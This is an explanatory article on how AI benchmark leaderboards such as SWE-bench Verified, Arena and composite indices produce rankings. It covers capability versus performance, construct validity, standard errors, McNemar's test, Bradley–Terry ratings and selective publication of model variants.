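# What AI benchmark leaderboards measure and what they cannot show about capability

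## How a leaderboard turns model answers into a ranking

An AI leaderboard is a published table that ranks AI models, or products built on them, by how well they did on a test. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, and a rule for grading the results. The grader decides whether each answer passes, and can be an answer key, software, another AI model or a person. The grades on all the items are combined into a score, most often the percentage of items passed.

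The publisher ranks models by sorting their scores. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) explain that a metric such as accuracy measures a model's performance, while its rank depends on the other models on the board. So a model whose answers stay the same can still drop from first place to fourth in a month if three models with higher scores come out.

People mostly use leaderboards to infer that a higher-ranked model is more capable than a lower-ranked one. Whether that follows depends on many things the table leaves out, including how much of the gap in scores is due to chance, what the test items really measure, and how much help each model had from the software around it. These are easier to judge with an understanding of how the ranking is produced.

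### Where benchmarks came from, and who uses them now

Benchmarking began with computer hardware. By 1976 it was fairly common for buyers to run the same program on several machines to decide which to purchase, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). AI researchers took up the idea in the 1980s. Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defense research agency, promoted what Jelinek called the Common Task Framework, in which many groups work on one well-defined problem and compare their results. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts that DARPA could make this the norm because it was one of the field's main funders.

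*More than Marketing?* (2024) traces "hill climbing" to DARPA's speech-to-text evaluation. Quick scoring let researchers make a change, measure it, and try another without waiting for an occasional formal assessment. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, also helped bring on a long slump in AI funding, because the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods.

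ImageNet had the opposite effect. From 2010 to 2017 its annual contest gave every group the same 1.2 million or so labeled photographs to train on, in 1,000 categories, and scored every entry on the same held-out images. The winning system in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, where an error means that the right label was not among the system's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet got this down to 16.4%. It was the only deep learning entry that year and finished about ten points ahead of the runner-up, as *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes, and within two years nearly all the entries used deep learning. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, against roughly 5% for a trained human, and the organizers retired the classification contest (*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the yearly figures). A test in that condition is saturated: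 the top scores sit so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate the entrants. Benchmarks now tend to saturate within one to three years, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

Leaderboards have since spread well beyond research. Organizations that want to build on an existing model use them to draw up a shortlist. Sayed and Schuldt propose a selection method that starts this way, though they warn against choosing on rankings alone. Developers also use leaderboards before a launch. Labs submit unreleased models for testing to Arena, formerly LMArena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Arena has told its users that their votes already affect how labs train models and which ones they release, but it sells evaluations to those labs, so it has some reason to stress its influence.

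Benchmarks also inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the coding benchmark SWE-bench as one of several tests the company used to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" risk level for autonomy in its safety framework. An error in the score matters more there than in choosing which model to buy, because a test that understates a model's ability could make a risky model look safe.

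### One SWE-bench task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the items in *SWE-bench* from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. On GitHub, which hosts these projects, users report bugs or request features by filing an "issue", and programmers respond with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code. The team collected about 93,000 pull requests and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded any case where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 items, each with a human solution and a set of tests that it passes.

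One item comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The issue is only a few lines long and contains the code that triggers the crash and the Python error for using the variable `kern` before it had a value.

The model gets the text of the issue and the whole codebase from before the human fix. For SymPy items, the codebase averages about 1,700 files and 678,000 lines, so finding the code to change is a large part of the task. The model does not get the tests or the fix itself. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

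Grading is automatic from there. A script resets the code to its old state, installs it, adds the tests from the original pull request and applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, the script tries to repair it, and if it still won't apply, the item scores zero. Otherwise the script runs two groups of tests:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. In the SymPy case, the new test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the expression `2*x/(x-1)`.
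- PASS_TO_PASS tests passed both before and after the human fix. They are regression tests, there to catch a patch that cures the bug and breaks something else. The median item has 51 of them.

The model resolves the item only if every test in both groups passes. There is no partial credit, so a patch that stops the crash but breaks one old feature scores the same as no patch. Jimenez and colleagues describe a near miss on an item from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. The model edited the correct function but wrote it as though a certain setting were always on. The attempt failed because one of the tests ran with the setting off.

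The last step is an average. If $r_i$ is 1 when the model resolves item $i$ and 0 when it does not, then over $N$ items

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

In 2023 the best model in the SWE-bench paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the benchmark's 2,294 items, or about 45. The following year OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 items, after 93 software developers had screened a large sample of the original for vague issues and unfair tests. Each item in the subset is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a system that resolves 350 scores 70.0% and is listed one row above a system that resolves 349.

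### Pass rates, votes and composite indices

SWE-bench Verified is an example of the most common kind of leaderboard, which ranks systems by their pass rate on a fixed test. At least three different parties run this test. Developers can run it themselves, on their own machines or in the cloud, and submit their results to the SWE-bench leaderboard. The resulting table mixes very different systems, from a model in a simple loop to products that make several attempts and review them. The SWE-bench team also runs its own comparison, labeled "bash only", in which every model works through the same minimal program and can use only a command line.

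Epoch AI, an outside evaluator, runs 484 of the 500 items in *SWE-bench Verified* because the other 16 do not work reliably on its infrastructure. Developers have also left out items. Epoch AI's page for the benchmark lists 477 items for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 489 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although later Anthropic releases used all 500. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore be percentages of different numbers of items.

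Evaluation settings can affect a score more than a few missing questions do. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch attributes the difference to evaluation settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts.

Arena ranks models by visitors' votes, without a fixed set of questions or an answer key. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The names appear afterward, and Arena's *FAQ* specifies that only votes cast before then count toward the ranking. Because visitors write the questions and do the grading, the board measures which answers people prefer, and these may not be the correct ones. A statistical model related to the Elo system in chess converts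 the wins and losses into ratings.

The site opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and two years later LMArena reported more than 3 million votes on over 400 models. It now keeps separate boards for text, web development, images, video and other uses. Arena runs the contest itself, and under its April 2026 rules a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears. Developers still have some influence over what voters see, because they can choose their model's standing instructions and anonymously test several unreleased variants before making one public.

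A composite index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. The current version of the Intelligence Index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), came out on October 27, 2026 and combines nine tests. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each count for a quarter of the score. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself and aims to give every model the same conditions. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. The index averages ordinary pass rates with other kinds of result, including a rescaled rating from a test in which AI judges compare business documents, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that a model completed 58% of the tasks.

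The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count. A statistical fit estimates how hard each benchmark is, and a model needs results on only four of them to get a score. Epoch chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The benchmark results come from Epoch's own runs, other leaderboards, and figures that developers published about their own models. Epoch concedes that developers may pick flattering results to report, and relies on the other two sources to reduce the effect.

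### Scaffolds, tools, budgets and refusals

A leaderboard row is usually labeled with a model's name, but the score is for that model in a particular setup. A few terms for the parts of that setup come up often.

A *scaffold*, or harness, is the software that prompts the model, runs its commands, returns the results and repeats these steps until the task ends. A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to open a file or run a program. The "bash only" comparison uses a deliberately simple scaffold.

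*Tool access* means the outside resources a model may use during the test, such as web search or a code interpreter. Rules differ even between tests from the same firm. Artificial Analysis lets models run code but not access the internet in AA-Briefcase, a test built on simulated business projects, while it allows web browsing in GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks.

The *inference budget* is the limit on how many attempts or how much time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a model may use on a task. AA-Briefcase allows up to 500 turns per task, and AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows, allows 50. Many models also have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much they think before answering. Leaderboards often show this setting after the model's name, so "Claude Opus 5.5 (max)" means Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting.

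A *refusal* is when a model declines a task for policy or safety reasons, for instance because a question about a virus looks like a request for help with a weapon. An *abstention* is when it declines because it does not know the answer. On a pass/fail test, both normally score zero, the same as a wrong answer. If a model refuses a SWE-bench item, for example, it produces no patch, so the tests fail. Sometimes the company that serves the model blocks the question. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times. It acknowledges that questions blocked by every available provider may lower a model's score, but considers the effect on its own index immaterial.

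## What capability means and how a score bears on it

A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, which cover the kind of task, the tools and budget the system gets, and how often it has to succeed. "This model can fix bugs" doesn't specify these conditions. A version somebody could check is "This model, with a command line and up to 500 turns, fixes at least 70% of reported bugs in open-source Python projects."

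*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) asks evaluators to identify the system they tested, including its version and any extra training, and to describe its settings, tools and token limits. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim without these details is a claim about only one test configuration.

### Capability, performance, propensity and usefulness

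Performance is what a system did on a particular run. A benchmark score summarizes performance, and readers have to infer capability from it. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with Kevin, who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when he is distracted or the room is dark, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a badly chosen prompt can cause a language model to fail at a task it is capable of doing.

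Propensity is what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, describe a model that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It produces worse schedules than it is able to. They also point out a mathematical difference. More capability never hurts, so in a standard model from educational testing the chance of success rises steadily with ability $\theta$ and falls with the item's difficulty $b$:

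$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The constant $a$ sets how sharply the chance rises, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. A propensity, on the other hand, can be too weak or too strong. If $\theta$ now stands for the strength of the propensity, success is likely only when it lies in a band between $b_l$ and $b_u$:

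$$P(\text{success}) \propto \sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Suppose a model with a bias toward red has to pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue one 101, even a slight bias leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds 200, the model can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted the propensities of models from six families and found that propensity and capability together predicted success better than either alone. They made the questions easy so that failures would come from bias. They expect other factors to matter more on typical benchmarks.

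Usefulness is what the system's work is worth to someone. It depends on things outside the model, like the price, the time it takes to check the work, and what the person would have done otherwise. A patch that takes half an hour to review may help a maintainer who doesn't know that part of the code but waste the time of one who could have written it in ten minutes.

### A refusal, a one-in-ten success and a remembered answer

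Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries". They use "tries" in a thin sense, meaning that the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at X. One way to test for this is to vary the input. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets the original question right but fails this test.

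Take a model that could solve a task but refuses. It has the capability, but its performance is zero, and so is its usefulness to the person asking. The cause is its propensity. Harding and Sharadin apply this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training that teaches many models to decline harmful requests. A little more training, or a cleverly written prompt, can often bring the old behavior back, so they conclude that this training mostly changes whether a model tries. The chance of passing an item then splits into two parts:

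$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{tries})$$

A model that attempts 70% of the items and passes 80% of those scores 56%. A model that attempts every item and passes 60% ranks higher, but it may well be less skilled, depending on whether the items the first model refused were unusually hard.

The definition has a problem if training works so well that no prompt ever gets the model to try. Most people would then say the ability was gone, even if the model would still succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that the ability be reachable through something the model has a realistic chance of doing.

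Whether a model that succeeds once in ten tries "can" do a task depends on how much reliability the claim requires. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) includes a minimum success rate in its definition of capability, to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. No single minimum suits every purpose. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful ability, one success may be enough to worry about. An average of 10% over a whole benchmark is also ambiguous, because a model could get it by solving the same tenth of the items every time or by having a one-in-ten chance on each.

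The usefulness of a model that succeeds one time in ten depends largely on whether someone can recognize the successful attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. That could be very valuable in mathematics, where software can check a proof, but it is close to worthless for sending payments, where every failed attempt does damage. In a 2026 comment to NIST, the US standards agency, researchers at Princeton University asked evaluators to treat reliability as a separate objective from accuracy. They drew on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 frontier models and called their findings preliminary.

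A model that remembers an answer can perform perfectly on a test but may lack the capability. Suppose a model saw the human repair to SymPy's `kernS` function during training and reproduces it. The patch passes every test, but this is little evidence that the model could fix a bug that nobody has fixed. Harding and Sharadin cite a real case in which GPT-4 had largely memorized a dataset of causes and effects that researchers were using to test causal reasoning. They accept that recall is enough in some settings. For example, if Kevin has memorized every vase an auctioneer will ever show him, he can do that auctioneer's job.

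### From a higher rank to a more capable model

Suppose model A scores 72% on a coding benchmark and model B scores 69%, and a reader concludes that A is the more capable model. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The gap is not noise. If it is, a rerun or a fresh set of similar items could easily put B first, and the scores don't support any ordering.
2. The items measure the skill they name. If they don't, A may still be better at these particular items, but the claim that A is better at coding falls.
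3. The score belongs to the model. If A had a better scaffold, the leaderboard compared two systems, and B might win with the same software around it.
4. The budgets are comparable, and relevant to the reader's purpose. If A spent ten times as much per task, the claim that A does better with equal resources falls. If both had budgets that no user would pay for, the order may not hold in ordinary use.
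5. The scoring treats refusals sensibly. Otherwise A may only be more willing to answer, and the claim of greater skill falls.
6. The tasks stand for capability overall. If they don't, A can still be the better coder, but the claim of an overall lead falls.

If a premise is false, A could still be more capable, but the ranking is no longer a good reason to think so. Many readers don't need the full conclusion. A company that plans to buy A's product with its scaffold included doesn't need to assume that the score is due to the model alone, and someone choosing a coding assistant doesn't need to assume that coding scores indicate ability at other tasks.

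### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

If having a capability means succeeding reliably under *some* conditions, an evaluator can establish it by finding one set of conditions where the model does so. To show that the model lacks the capability, the evaluator would have to rule out every prompt, tool and setting that might have worked. A failure may therefore show only weak elicitation, meaning that the evaluator didn't get the model to perform as well as it can.

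The evaluation group METR wrote guidelines that sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. "Spurious" failures include those where a bug cuts off the task instructions, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or it submits an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR wants evaluators to fix these and rerun the task, or even count the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, for example when the model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. Another category covers tradeoffs, where a fix could hurt performance on other tasks, such as when a model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups.

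Passing a test is evidence of a capability only if the model passed by using that capability. Luck, memorized answers, faulty graders and shortcuts can all produce passes without it. Harding and Sharadin give the example of BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as answering yes when the two statements shared enough words, and it did worse on examples where those rules give the wrong answer. Even when a pass does come from the capability, it is evidence only for the kind of task, the conditions and the success rate in the test.

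Failures become better evidence as more effort goes into avoiding them. One failed item is weak evidence, because the cause could be ambiguous wording or an error in reading the model's answer, as *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out. If evaluators have supplied good tools and fixed the spurious failures, and a second team has tried and failed to improve the result, the remaining failures are decent evidence of a real limit, though not proof. For someone who will only ever use a fixed product, a failure of that product may be all that matters.

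Readers often can't tell how hard the testers tried. Gringras and Salahshoor audited research drawn from 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on reasoning models, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on. They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general, so one cheap model's failure on poor settings can be reported as AI being unable to do the task. They did not rerun the tests, so they don't know how many results would change.

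Rankings are harder to interpret than individual scores. The tasks model A passes can establish a minimum for its capability. But "A is more capable than B" is partly a claim about what model B can't do, so it depends on assuming that B failed tasks because it lacked the ability.

Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to compare each model under the conditions that suit it best. HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford, used the same prompts for all models, on the grounds that prompts are part of user behavior. The dispute is partly over whether the test should support claims about what a model can do at its best or about what people will get when they use it in a standard way. Harding and Sharadin's approach fits the first kind of claim better, but the model that looks most capable may be the one whose evaluators spent the most effort finding good prompts.

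### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's scores are evidence about the ability in question. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers needed a way to check tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They ask whether the items cover all the important parts of the ability, whether scores predict later performance, and whether results agree more with other tests of the same ability than with tests of different ones. AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators, falls short on coverage. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so you can't infer from a high score how well a model will do with large numbers.

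*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how benchmark designers deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 expert reviewers read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark.

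The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, what task it used, how it scored answers, and what its authors claimed. GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is solving grade-school word problems, and its score is the share of answers that exactly match the key.

Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness" in tests of model behavior. So only about 41% of the papers had a widely accepted definition. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% compared models using uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which help readers judge whether a lead is due to chance.

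These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers coded 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including those used by some of today's prominent leaderboards. A benchmark can also be valid even if its creators never argued that it was. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school math, although its creators did not analyze the errors models made. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of general logical reasoning.

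### The exact quantity a comparison estimates

Statisticians call the quantity a number is meant to estimate its *estimand*. The question "Which agent is better?" has no estimand until someone specifies the mix of tasks, who grades them and what resources the agents get. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at NIST, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which people often confuse. As the trade site ExecutiveGov explains, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. A system can have the highest benchmark accuracy on the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified without good evidence that it is the best at fixing Python bugs in general.

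Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, turns this into a procedure for deciding whether public results support a winner between two agents. The user first states the target mix of tasks, the source of the grades and the smallest gap that matters, which Huang sets at 2 percentage points. Each agent's score is then a weighted average,

$$\hat{\psi}(a) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\hat{p}_{a,x}$$

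where $\hat{p}_{a,x}$ is agent $a$'s success rate on task group $x$ and $\pi(x)$ is that group's share of the target mix. The pair gets the first of these labels that applies:

- *Unsupported*: the target mix includes a group of tasks that one of the agents never ran.
- *Verifier-sensitive*: expert grades and automatic grades pick different winners.
- *Underpowered*: the 95% interval for the gap includes zero, or the gap is under 2 points.
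- *Target-sensitive*: the target mix reverses the published order, or clearly moves the gap by more than 2 points.
- *Stable*: none of the above, so the data support a winner.

In simulations where Huang knew the right label, the procedure found it in 95.7% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario.

Huang gave each of the 12 code repositories in SWE-bench Verified equal weight. An agent running Claude 4.5 Opus had a raw score of 79.2%, just ahead of one running Doubao-Seed-Code at 78.8%. With equal weights, they scored 76.8% and 78.0%, which reversed their order. But the intervals around these equal-weight scores, 69.0% to 83.3% and 69.4% to 84.6%, overlap far too much to say that either agent is better.

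Huang did the same for every pair in the SWE-bench top ten and for agents on four other leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Pairs compared | Pairs with a supported winner |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, top ten | 45 | 5 |
| AgentRewardBench (web tasks) | 6 | 4 |
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 6 | 0 |
| DataAgentBench (questions about data) | 28 | at most 18 |
| Open Agent, top twelve | 66 | 66 |

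Of the other 40 SWE-bench pairs, 39 were underpowered and one was target-sensitive. The five pairs that did have a winner are weak evidence as a group, because about two of 45 separate 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance if all ten agents were equally good. When Huang used intervals that allow for all 45 comparisons at once, no pair had a winner.

The ten agents may still differ in ability, and we can't infer anything from this about the gap between first place and fiftieth. Weighting repositories equally probably adds to the uncertainty too, because a few items from a small repository can then change the score a lot.

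The source of the grades mattered too. On AgentRewardBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first when human experts did the grading, but GPT-4o ranked first when GPT-4o mini did. Open Agent's clean sweep is weaker evidence than it looks, because that leaderboard publishes only aggregate scores. Huang could check whether the order held across groups of tasks, but couldn't measure the uncertainty that comes from individual items.

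## When a gap between two ranks is a real difference

Huang could not tell which agent was better in most pairs of top SWE-bench agents, even with 500 items. Neighboring models are often only a point or two apart, and chance alone can produce gaps of that size. How large a gap must be to show a real difference depends on the number of items, whether both models answered the same ones, and how many entries someone tried before publishing the best.

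### The standard error of a pass rate

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. A model has some true pass rate $p$ over the whole pool, and its benchmark score estimates $p$. The standard error is how far such an estimate typically falls from $p$.

Each item gives a 1 with probability $p$ and a 0 otherwise, so its variance (the average squared distance from $p$) is

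$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent items add up, so the number of passes out of $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that number divided by $n$, which divides the variance by $n^2$. Taking the square root gives

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 198}$, or about 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 74% to 86%.

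A comparison of two models has to allow for the error in both scores. If the tests were independent, the variances add, and the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{2.8^2 + 2.8^2}$, or about 4.0 points. The gap then has to be nearly 8 points before its 95% interval excludes zero. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so the test would need about 3,100 questions for the interval around a 2-point gap to exclude zero.

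Related questions make the standard error larger than the simple formula gives. The math test MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that gets a problem wrong in French will often get it wrong in German too. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.62 points after allowing for this, against 0.86 from the simple formula. On DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the simple one.

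Epoch AI tested how much the wording of the prompt affects scores on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. Popular testing programs word the prompt differently and use different temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Epoch tried several combinations on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. A 6-point difference could move a model several places on a leaderboard, but with so few questions it was not statistically significant. Scores also varied within this range when Epoch kept the setup the same. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the prompt made a difference, but it doesn't rule out an effect of a few points.

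Repeated runs reduce the part of the error that comes from randomness in the answers. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Answering every item twice cuts the variance by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of items. That remaining variance matters when estimating generalized accuracy, but not benchmark accuracy.

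### Two models on the same items

Leaderboards usually give every model the same items, which makes comparisons more precise. An unusually hard set of items lowers both models' scores, so much of that error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. McNemar's test counts only the items on which the two models got different results. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, explains that items both models pass or both fail carry no information about which is better. If the models are equally good, each remaining item is equally likely to favor either one.

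Suppose that on 500 shared tasks, 30 are solved only by model A and 20 only by model B. A leads by 10 tasks, or 2 percentage points. With $b = 30$ and $c = 20$, the version of the test in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{81}{50} = 1.62$$

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Fifty fair coin tosses split 30–20 or more unevenly about 20% of the time. A 33–17 split, a lead of 3.2 points, would have been significant.

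The same 2-point lead can also be strong evidence. If A solved 10 tasks that B missed, and B solved none that A missed, equal models would produce a result this lopsided about 0.2% of the time. The total scores are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell the cases apart.

In the 30–20 case, pairing still gives the lead a much smaller margin of error, 2.8 points either way. If the scores were 72% and 70%, treating the tests as independent would double that to 5.6 points. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that once models are paired, randomness in their answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging repeated runs is especially useful for comparisons.

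*DRBENCHER* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare six models on 268 shared questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 20.1%. Its lead over Gemini Flash, which scored 18.4%, was not significant ($p = 0.243$), but its lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, was significant ($p < 0.001$).

False alarms also build up over many comparisons, as they could have with Huang's 45 SWE-bench pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six pairs showed a "significant" difference. Mandujano Reyes then compared six small open models, which scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correcting for the number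 of comparisons, and three did afterward.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. In the 30–20 example, A is still the better bet on this evidence if both models cost the same, but the result would be a poor reason to pay much more for A.

### What a rating gap means

Arena has votes instead of pass rates, and it turns them into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each model a single rating $R$ and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. On the usual 400-point scale,

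$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The fitting procedure finds the ratings that best account for all the votes. If model A is rated 10 points above model B, A should win about 51.4% of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. With a gap of 100 points, A should win about 64%.

On November 22, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its text board with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. That lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51.0%. Even against the 15th-place model, which had 1,493 points, the leader's expected win rate was only about 55%.

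Small gaps like these can be real if there are enough votes. Distinguishing a 51.0% win rate from an even split would take roughly 9,500 direct votes between two models, and Arena had more than 9.2 million votes spread over 427 models. Ratings for new entries are much less certain. With 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, the 95% interval for a rating extends roughly 20 points either way, enough to cover the distance from first place to about sixth on that day's board.

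The intervals are only right if the statistical model's assumptions hold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists three of them: the votes are an unbiased sample, wins are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C), and chains of matches connect all the AI models. Arena has found and corrected some biases itself. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favored the answer on the left, and models from the company whose model had handled the earlier part of the chat had an advantage. Arena added a term for each bias to its calculation.

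A close ranking can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) describes how to search for the most influential votes, remove them, and recalculate the ratings. It reports that removing a handful can change which models rank highest.

### What voters reward

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often Arena's voters prefer the correct answer. They selected math problems with a definite answer from 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025. They had two AI models check the responses and kept the 2,143 cases where the checkers agreed. When one response was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Voters tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as taxes and discount rates.

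When both responses were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. The winning answers were often concise, detailed or clearly structured. These preferences may be useful to a company building a chatbot, but they don't measure which model is better at math. The dataset also had more than 1,000 prompts that were just greetings, such as "hi there", and voters chose a winner in 79% of them.

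The overall order depends on what visitors ask about, and around 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking in each with the overall ranking, using a correlation where 1 means the same order. The correlation was above 0.93 for server and storage questions, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. Minimax-m1 was 19th overall but first in math, where it had 138 wins and 30 losses. Rankings in small categories are noisier, so some of these differences are probably due to chance, but minimax-m1's math record is far too lopsided to be explained that way.

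The order still changes with the category. On the November day when Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth overall, 25 points behind, but first in creative writing. In software and IT, Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point, and Claude Opus 4.7 was fifth, compared with tenth overall. A change in the mix of questions could therefore change the overall order even if every model stayed the same.

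### Picking the best of several entries

These calculations assume that nobody chose which results to publish after seeing them. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants of a model and publishes only the one with the highest score. Their scores differ only by chance, and the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. After 1,000 votes each, one standard deviation is about 11 rating points, so the published variant would gain around 17 points from luck. A gain of that size would have lifted the fifth-placed model on the November board to second.

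Singh and colleagues found that this kind of private testing was common on what was then Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

The Leaderboard Illusion describes a test of how much luck affects Chatbot Arena scores. Researchers secretly entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from testing many variants, but it gives the size of that gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

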